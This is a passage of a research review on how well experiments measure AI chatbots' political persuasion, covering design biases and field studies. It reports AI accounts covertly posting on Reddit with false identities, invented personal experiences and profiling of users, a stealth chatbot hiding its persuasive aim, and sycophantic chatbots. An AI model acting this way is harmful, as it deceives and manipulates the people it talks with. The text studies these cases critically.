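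If people can miss a reversal of that size, they could easily miss a chatbot moving them by 10 points out of 100. This evidence is indirect, though, because Hall and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone. Their participants failed to notice a false record of their opinion, and some may have trusted the form over their memory or read the statements carelessly. People might be better at noticing a change in their own opinion during a conversation when they know that someone is arguing with them.

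### What people can report correctly

People can tell whether a chatbot told them something new or made a strong argument by remembering the conversation, without having to imagine how things might have gone otherwise. Several experiments suggest that they do this fairly well. They said they learned less and rated the arguments as weaker when an AI made fewer claims, and they rated sensible moral advice far above nonsense. People can also be right about why they changed their minds. In the conspiracy experiments, those whose belief had fallen further tended to credit factual arguments, which did turn out to matter.

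People seem to notice how much information a chatbot gave them, but not how much of it was false. They can also know that they learned a lot without knowing how much it changed their opinion. A high rating for how much they learned is a reason to suspect influence, but it doesn't show how much their opinion changed, or even in which direction.

Researchers could use the two-step question to test this in chatbot experiments. Suppose people average 60 out of 100 after a persuasive conversation and the control group averages 50. If the persuaded group guesses that it would have averaged 57 without the conversation, it has recognised 3 of the 10 points on average. Researchers could then check whether people who report learning more also recognise more of the effect.

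## How laboratory measurements of persuasion can mislead

Checking people's reports against measured persuasion only helps if the measurement is sound. Several common features of chatbot experiments can make a persuasive effect look larger or smaller than it is. Some distort every chatbot's effect in roughly the same way, so the measured sizes are wrong but the chatbots are still ranked correctly. Errors that change the ranking are a bigger problem when testing whether ratings predict persuasion.

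### What the control conversation subtracts

In this invented example, people start at an average of 40 out of 100 and end up at 52 after a persuasive conversation. The size of the persuasive effect depends on what the control group did instead.

| What the control group did | Its later average | Persuasive effect | What the effect still includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 11 | Everything the conversation did |
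| Chatted with an AI about a neutral topic | 42 | 10 | Thinking about the issue, plus the arguments |
| Had a balanced chat about the issue | 43 | 9 | Hearing mainly one side |
| Read a message arguing for the same side | 49 | 3 | The extra effect of conversation |

A control group that does nothing between the two opinion questions shows how much answers drift without a persuasive chat, including through regression to the mean. A control group that has a neutral chat also accounts for tiredness and for the experience of talking with an AI. Neither control makes people think about the issue, so any change that comes from thinking about it counts as persuasion by the chatbot.

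Using a balanced chat as the comparison removes the effect of simply discussing the subject, but a balanced chat can itself change opinions. In the defence spending experiment by Wise and colleagues, preferred spending fell after a neutral discussion of the subject. Using a written message as the comparison removes most of the effect of the arguments, which is why GPT-4o's advantage over a message in the 2025 British experiments was only 2.9 points, although its full effect was about three times as large.

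Effects from studies with different control groups aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things. The choice of control group matters less when several chatbots share one, because their effects are all measured against the same baseline.

### Answers given to please the researchers

Participants in a chatbot experiment can easily guess what the researchers expect, since they answer the same question before and after hearing arguments for one side. If some move their second answer toward that side to be helpful, the measured persuasive effect will be too large.

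Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand, for example that people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. In some surveys, they also offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, this raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, but it made no detectable difference in two samples from a survey company.

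Some participants might have guessed the hypothesis without help. Those who guessed it correctly in one experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in the next, though the difference was not significant. They made up 38% of the sample, so even if the whole difference came from trying to please the researchers, it would add only 2 to 3 points to the average effect.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) estimated bounds on demand effects in 11 standard economics tasks. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30. A demand effect of this size would leave most of a 10-point effect on policy opinions intact, but it would be larger than the 1.4 points by which each chatbot moved American voters.

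Demand effects could also be larger in chatbot experiments than in surveys. Mummolo and Peterson found that many participants who had read the hypothesis still couldn't pick it from a short list. According to the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a researcher named Sood raised the resulting objection that people who don't read the instructions can't act on them. Someone who writes replies to a chatbot for several minutes is probably paying more attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement check.

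Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects lasting months are hard to explain as participants' attempts to please, but most of the AI's effect had faded by then. Such attempts are less likely to explain the AI's lead over human persuaders. Both argued for the same positions, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, so the pressure to please should have been similar. It could still have been somewhat stronger with the AI if its longer messages made the expected answer more obvious.

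The experiment that revealed a chatbot's instructions provides some further evidence. People who knew exactly which position the chatbot was instructed to promote moved only half as far towards it as people who were not told. However, they learned the aims of a campaign, not those of the researchers, and people may be more willing to please a researcher than a campaign.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson argue in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. To measure these effects, researchers can deliberately change what participants think is expected. For example, they could tell some people in the persuasive group that they expect agreement to rise and others that they expect it to fall. If the persuasive effect is 12 points in the first case and 8 in the second, the effect without any demand should lie in between, as long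 as the hints are stronger than people's own guesses about what the researchers expect.

### Asking the same question twice

Most chatbot experiments measure opinions both before and after the conversation, which reduces the number of people needed for the same precision:

$$\text{people needed when asking twice} = (1 - r^2) \times \text{people needed when asking once}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. At a correlation of 0.8, asking twice takes 36% as many people.

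Asking people for their opinion both before and after a message could make its persuasive effect look too small, because people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with asking only afterwards in six experiments, and found that asking twice tended to give the same results with much better precision. In one of the experiments, many people whose answers had changed said that their opinion hadn't, which suggests that they didn't remember their first answer and so could hardly have been trying to repeat it.

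A larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), did find a bias. It covered six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total. Asking participants the same question twice reduced 16 of the 18 effects, by an average of about 20% (95% interval 11% to 29%), and roughly halved the standard errors. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the bias. None of the experiments involved a conversation, so the figure for chatbots could be different.

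Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Large chatbot experiments may be an exception. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 30, asking once gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Asking twice would cut it to about 0.7, but a 20% bias would shrink a true effect of 10 points to 8. For a true effect of 3 points, the bias would be only 0.6 points, so asking twice would be more accurate.

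Asking participants for their opinions twice is the better choice for ranking chatbots if it shrinks all their effects by the same percentage, because that leaves correlations unchanged. Researchers who also want to know the true size of the effects could ask a random subset of participants only once.

Some experiments go further and have each person take part in both a persuasive and a control conversation, in random order. The influence of one conversation may then carry over into the next. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that combining the results from both rounds gives, on average,

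$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where τ is the persuasive effect and δ is the carryover from a control conversation minus the carryover from a persuasive one. Suppose a persuasive conversation still raises answers by 4 points in the next round, while a control conversation has no lasting influence. Then δ is −4, and the estimate is 2 points too low.

Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually too weak to justify combining them. They recommend that researchers explain why the two kinds of carryover should be about equal and report how large a difference would overturn the result. The first round alone always gives a fair comparison. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where many people had several conversations about different issues, the AI also had the lead in people's first sessions.

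### People who drop out

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay that way if people drop out. If people who dislike being argued with quit the persuasive conversation, those who remain will be easier to persuade and the effect will look too large. The ratings will also leave out the people who liked the chatbot least, which narrows the range of scores and usually weakens the correlation between liking and opinion change.

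*Lee bounds* show how much dropout could change a measured effect. Suppose researchers assign ten people to each group. All ten finish the control conversation, and their later opinion scores are 12, 24, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 76 and 88, which average 50. Only eight finish the persuasive conversation, and their scores average 62, so the apparent effect is 12 points.

Two people in the control group are presumably of the kind who would have quit the persuasive conversation, but nobody knows which two. The calculation therefore removes the two most extreme people on each side in turn:

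- Without the two lowest answers, the control average is 58 and the effect is 4 points.
- Without the two highest answers, the control average is 42 and the effect is 20 points.

Ignoring sampling error, the effect on people who would finish whichever conversation they were assigned is between 4 and 20 points. This assumes that nobody would finish the persuasive conversation but quit the control one.

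The bounds are much narrower when the groups lose similar numbers of people. If opinions are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, a one-percentage-point difference in dropout could shift the effect by at most about 0.8 points in either direction, and a five-point difference by 3.3. In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left after being matched with a partner. Dropout differed between groups in two of the studies, but the AI's lead over human persuaders remained positive even at the lower bound.

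The best remedy is to ask for a final opinion even if someone ends the conversation early. Researchers should also keep the survey short. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the usual case for measuring opinions twice assumes the extra questions don't make any participants drop out.

### Which issues the chatbot argues about

A chatbot will seem more persuasive if researchers choose issues on which people change their opinions easily. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose such issues. That makes sense in a study of whether disclosure reduces persuasion, since there must be some persuasion to reduce. But the 12.6-point change they found without a label doesn't show how far the same chatbot would move opinions on a typical issue.

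In the contest between AI and expert humans, the debaters voted on which positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else argued for the same ones. This probably favoured the debaters, which makes the AI's lead over them more convincing. It may also have made both the AI and the debaters more persuasive than they would be on randomly chosen issues.

The AI's lead over human persuaders also depended on people's starting opinions. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

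The choice of issues can reverse the ranking of two chatbots. Suppose chatbot A moves people 15% of the way from their starting opinion to 100, and chatbot B moves them 10% of the way. If A argues about an issue where people start at 70, its effect is 4.5 points. If B argues about an issue where people start at 30, its effect is 7 points. B would look more persuasive, although A would have the larger effect on either issue. Researchers can prevent this by drawing issues at random from a broad list and testing every chatbot on every issue drawn.

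### Rating scales and question order

A single question gives a noisier measure than an average of several. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the three opinion questions together had a reliability of 0.90, which implies about 0.75 for one question alone. The difference becomes larger when researchers subtract an earlier opinion from a later one:

$$\text{reliability of change} = \frac{\text{reliability of each measurement} - r}{1 - r}$$

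where *r* is again the correlation between the earlier and later measurements. If *r* is 0.8 with three questions, the reliability of the change is 0.50. With one question, *r* would fall to about 0.67 and the reliability of the change to 0.25. A true between-person correlation of 0.5 between liking and opinion change would then appear as 0.35 with three questions and 0.25 with one, even if the researchers measured liking perfectly. Teng and colleagues used one question for liking and one for convincingness, so noise would have weakened any correlation they calculated with those ratings too.

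Random error in people's answers doesn't change the average persuasive effect in points, but it spreads the answers out, which makes the effect smaller in standard deviation units. *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* argues that this bias usually matters more than how researchers weight the questions.

Measurements can also mislead when most scores are near one end of the scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found average anger ratings of only 1.7 to 1.9 on a 7-point scale, which left little room to detect whether a chatbot made people less angry. Similarly, if most people give every chatbot 90 or more out of 100 for liking, the ratings can't separate a pleasant chatbot from an exceptionally pleasant one, and liking will look like a poor predictor. A small pilot study would reveal this in time to change the questions.

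The order of questions can also make liking look like a better predictor of persuasion than it is, because people's first answer can influence their second. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants for their evaluations after their final opinion, and acknowledge that they therefore can't show whether arguing back reduced persuasion. Randomising the order would show whether it matters, but people would still answer both kinds of question about the same conversation.

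### A study that could test whether liking predicts persuasion

A better design would take ratings and opinions from different people. Researchers would create many chatbots that differ in manner and arguments, then randomly assign participants to talk with one of them or have a neutral control conversation. All the chatbots would argue about the same randomly chosen issues, taking each side equally often. After the conversation, a random subgroup of each group would only rate the chatbot, and the rest would only give their opinions. If one subgroup happened to be unusually receptive, this would not affect the chatbot's results in the other.

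Average liking and persuasive effect could still be correlated because people like a chatbot that has convinced them. Having the raters talk with the chatbot about a neutral topic would reduce this problem, since their ratings would then reflect its manner rather than its success at persuasion.

The number of chatbots needed for an 80% chance of detecting a between-condition correlation *r* is approximately

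$$n = 3 + \left( \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}} \right)^2$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For a correlation of 0.5, the lower part of the fraction is 0.549. Dividing 2.80 by 0.549 gives 5.1, the square of which is 26, so the study needs 29 chatbots. A correlation of 0.3 would take 85. With 15 conditions, as in the first petition study, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 is only about 48%. With eight, as in the second, it is 23%.

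The 29 chatbots would be enough if researchers knew each chatbot's liking score and persuasive effect exactly. But both are estimates, and their errors weaken the observed correlation. The next table assumes that 144 people rate each chatbot, 324 others provide each outcome, and average liking has a standard deviation of 5 points across chatbots. It also assumes that every outcome has a true correlation of 0.5 with liking.

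| Outcome | Assumed standard deviation of true effects between chatbots | Chatbots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion straight after the conversation | 3 points | 37 |
| Opinion a month later, with 40% of the effect left | 1.2 points | 57 |
| Signing a petition | 2.2 percentage points | 86 |
| Opinion after five to ten months, with a seventh left | 0.4 points | More than 220 |

Delayed opinions and actions are better evidence of real influence, but measuring them requires more chatbots because the differences are smaller or the answers noisier. Some participants also drop out before the follow-up. About two-thirds of participants answered Hackenburg and colleagues' later policy questions. At that rate, the version with a one-month follow-up would need about 35,000 people, plus a control group, still fewer than half as many as took part in the 2025 British experiments.

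## Evidence from everyday use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the subject of the conversation and paid people to take part. Outside a study, people usually open a chatbot to get help with something, and politics may never come up. A recent field experiment suggests that these differences matter a lot.

### Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's prior view without revealing its aim. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

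Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If the three groups were about equal in size and people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the stealth effect would have a margin of error of about 0.05. The effect could then be zero, but it is unlikely to be more than a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

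The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 11 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30. This is similar to the effects in the British policy experiments, so stubborn participants or an unusually difficult policy can't explain why the stealth chatbot did so little. The 21-percentage-point figure makes the open conversation's effect look even larger, probably because many people started close to the line between yes and no. If opinions were normally distributed, a uniform shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move at most about 14 in every 100 people across any line.

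The tenfold gap has several possible causes, the most obvious being that the policy may rarely have come up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use. Some requests for information concern politics, but few probably concern one particular economic policy.

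The next table shows how strongly the stealth arguments must have affected the people who encountered them to produce an average effect of 0.034, depending on how many people encountered them.

| Users who encountered the arguments | Effect on those users (SD units) | As a share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 189% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
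| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

If the policy came up for only one user in ten, the stealth arguments could have been nearly as persuasive as an open conversation. People who often discuss politics with a chatbot might then be about as easy to influence as participants in a survey experiment. If the policy came up for everyone, the arguments had little effect, and chatbots would have little influence even on these people.

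The stealth chatbot may also have argued less, because it had to answer the user's question and fit its arguments around the answer, whereas an openly persuasive chatbot can devote every reply to its case. Users may also have read the stealth chatbot's arguments less closely. Someone who asks how a tax change affects their pay may skim the reply for the figure, while someone in a debate has to read the arguments to respond to them. Some of the stealth arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, giving their effect time to fade.

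Demand effects could have inflated the result of the open conversation, because participants could see which view the chatbot was promoting. Subtracting 0.13, the average bound on such effects in the economics experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, would leave 0.23, still almost seven times the stealth effect. Secrecy itself probably did not cause the gap, since in the disclosure experiment, revealing a chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive.

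Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable for the average user of a general-purpose chatbot, but it applies less well to people who seek out such conversations.

### The Reddit experiment

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so a persuader there already has their attention. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the accounts' 1,532 comments, which moderators released after the experiment became public.

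For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies. An AI judge picked one in a tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from the poster's earlier posts. A third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won *deltas*, the marks ChangeMyView users award when a comment changes their view.

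The AI accounts reportedly won 6 to 12 deltas each. A delta is some evidence of influence, because nobody paid the users or told them they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to please the researchers. But it is still a self-report, much like an answer to "did this change your mind?", and such answers often got the direction of an effect wrong in Graham and Coppock's experiments. Users might award a delta for a clever point that didn't change their opinion, or to end a long argument graciously. They might also change their minds later and never return to say so.

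Deltas also lack a comparison group. People who post on ChangeMyView invite others to change their view, and human commenters might have persuaded many of them anyway. To measure a persuasive effect, the researchers would have had to randomly choose which posts received an AI comment and ask all posters for their opinion in the same way before and after.

The same problem affected how the AI accounts chose what to write. Comments had won deltas in the past because people said the comments had changed their minds, and the AI judge only predicted which comments would succeed.

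Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis is more informative about the AI's tactics. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience that it could not have had, and in 75% it cited outside sources. Nearly all the comments disagreed with the user, though most also conceded something. The AI's counterarguments were more adversarial than human ones on the forum and relied more on outside sources. The released comments don't show which of these tactics worked, partly because the release doesn't identify the model or method behind each comment.

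The experiment drew strong ethical objections. Users had not agreed to take part, the accounts used false identities, and the researchers had profiled people from their posting histories. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning.

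### Getting people's attention

ChangeMyView is unusual because most people don't ask strangers to argue with them about politics. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A person first receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. Survey experiments with chatbots mainly measure the second step, because researchers arrange for participants to receive the message.

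To measure how many people would talk with a chatbot, one research team ran an ad through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a survey experiment by the same team, persuasion raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. If the chatbot were equally persuasive on Meta, the effect a month later would average 0.04 points across everyone who saw the ad.

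A chatbot would cost an estimated $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for online video ads. This comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey experiment is assumed to survive in the real world. The calculation assumes that the chatbot keeps its whole effect but that the video keeps only 1%, the lowest of twelve experts' estimates. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter.

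Newer models have improved at the second step. The models in the 2025 study were no more persuasive than campaign ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the seven models they tested were more persuasive than such ads in survey experiments with 19,145 people. However, better arguments don't get more people to talk with a chatbot in the first place.

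In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), the communication researcher Felix Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The evidence for the last claim is mixed. In the British policy experiments, people who initially disagreed changed their views the most, but American voters' preferences between presidential candidates barely changed.

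In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of influence outside experiments and finds almost none. In one campaign for the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters answered a chatbot's text messages, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand targeted voters. An hour is a demanding standard, though, because the conversations that changed opinions in experiments typically lasted 6 to 14 minutes. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns also use these messages to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to change their minds.

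Tadepalli's evidence from the election result is weaker. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted in key races. The ads therefore probably didn't cause a large swing, but a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. AI-generated ads are also very different from conversations with a chatbot.

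Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch. Even so, the cases fit the general argument, since some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts when nobody else was replying.

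### Influence without a persuader

The argument about attention applies best to campaigns and governments that need to find an audience. A popular chatbot already has an audience, so if its ordinary answers lean towards one side, it could influence people even though nobody has told it to persuade them.

Several studies have tested chatbots without persuasive instructions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants talked aloud with versions of GPT-4o that expressed opposing opinions on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Both versions shifted participants' opinions, though neither was told to change anyone's mind. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot without a persuasive goal reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade. In the study by Potter and colleagues, some Trump supporters reduced their support after talking with AI models that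 had no instructions to persuade, though some might have done so anyway.

Chatbots that are given an opinion can affect people differently from ordinary ones. Ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues, and an ordinary model made people's decisions less extreme in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. An ordinary chatbot could therefore influence people in ways other than through a default slant, and its balanced answers might even offset that slant.

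A slanted chatbot could matter even if it moved people no further than Kalla's chatbot did. Kalla's chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, and much of its influence would have cancelled out in the group's average opinion. A slanted chatbot would push everyone the same way, so a shift of one percentage point among millions of users could change the result of a close vote, if views on policies carried over to votes.

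People may also resist a chatbot less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking with a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because people see little point in trying to persuade one. This may not apply to political subjects. In the 2025 immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's effect.

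Some people also choose to discuss politics with a chatbot, so it already has their attention when they ask, for example, which candidate has the better housing plan. Campaigns have started trying to influence the answers. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that supports liberal candidates, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system to influence chatbots' answers, so the estimate may be optimistic. People who ask for political information may be unusually interested in politics, and their opinions may be harder to change.

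### Liking as a reason to return

People who like a chatbot may come back and hear more of its arguments, which could increase its influence even if liking it doesn't make any single conversation more persuasive.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by *e* points in the same direction, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

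$$e + ke + k^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-k}$$

If people keep 80% of the shift each week, they keep about 41% after four weeks, which is close to what remained of GPT-4o's effect after a month in the British experiments. Someone who talks with the chatbot every week will then approach a total shift of 5 times *e*, but someone who talks with it every four weeks will approach only 1.7 times *e*. A well-liked chatbot that moves people 2 points in a weekly conversation would eventually shift them by about 10 points, as would one that moves them 6 points every four weeks.

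The model tends to overstate the effect of repeated use, because it assumes that every conversation is about the same issue and that the tenth is as persuasive as the first. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of use produced almost no accumulated effect. But persuasion can last longer than the model assumes. In the 2025 immigration experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

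The evidence that people return to chatbots because they like them is indirect. People tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which these chatbots validated users' views almost 50% more than other humans did. But preferring a chatbot in a study doesn't show that someone will return to it. People were less willing to use AI again after DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warning, which is more direct evidence, but willingness is only a stated intention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and feel a personal connection with them, but tested only single conversations.

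People may keep using a chatbot more because it is useful than because they like it. Of the 625 active ChatGPT users Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied, 84.4% said productivity was their most frequent reason for using AI. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work may use it every day without particularly enjoying it, and might keep using it even if its political answers annoyed them.

If people do return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, the extra conversations may mostly repeat what they already think. That could make them more certain, but it would be unlikely to change their minds. Liking a chatbot would more easily change people's minds if they liked it for other reasons, such as its humour or its help with their work, and it also had a political slant. Researchers could test this by adapting Kalla's design to randomly vary a chatbot's friendliness and political slant, count how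 often people return and discuss politics, and measure their opinions several months later.
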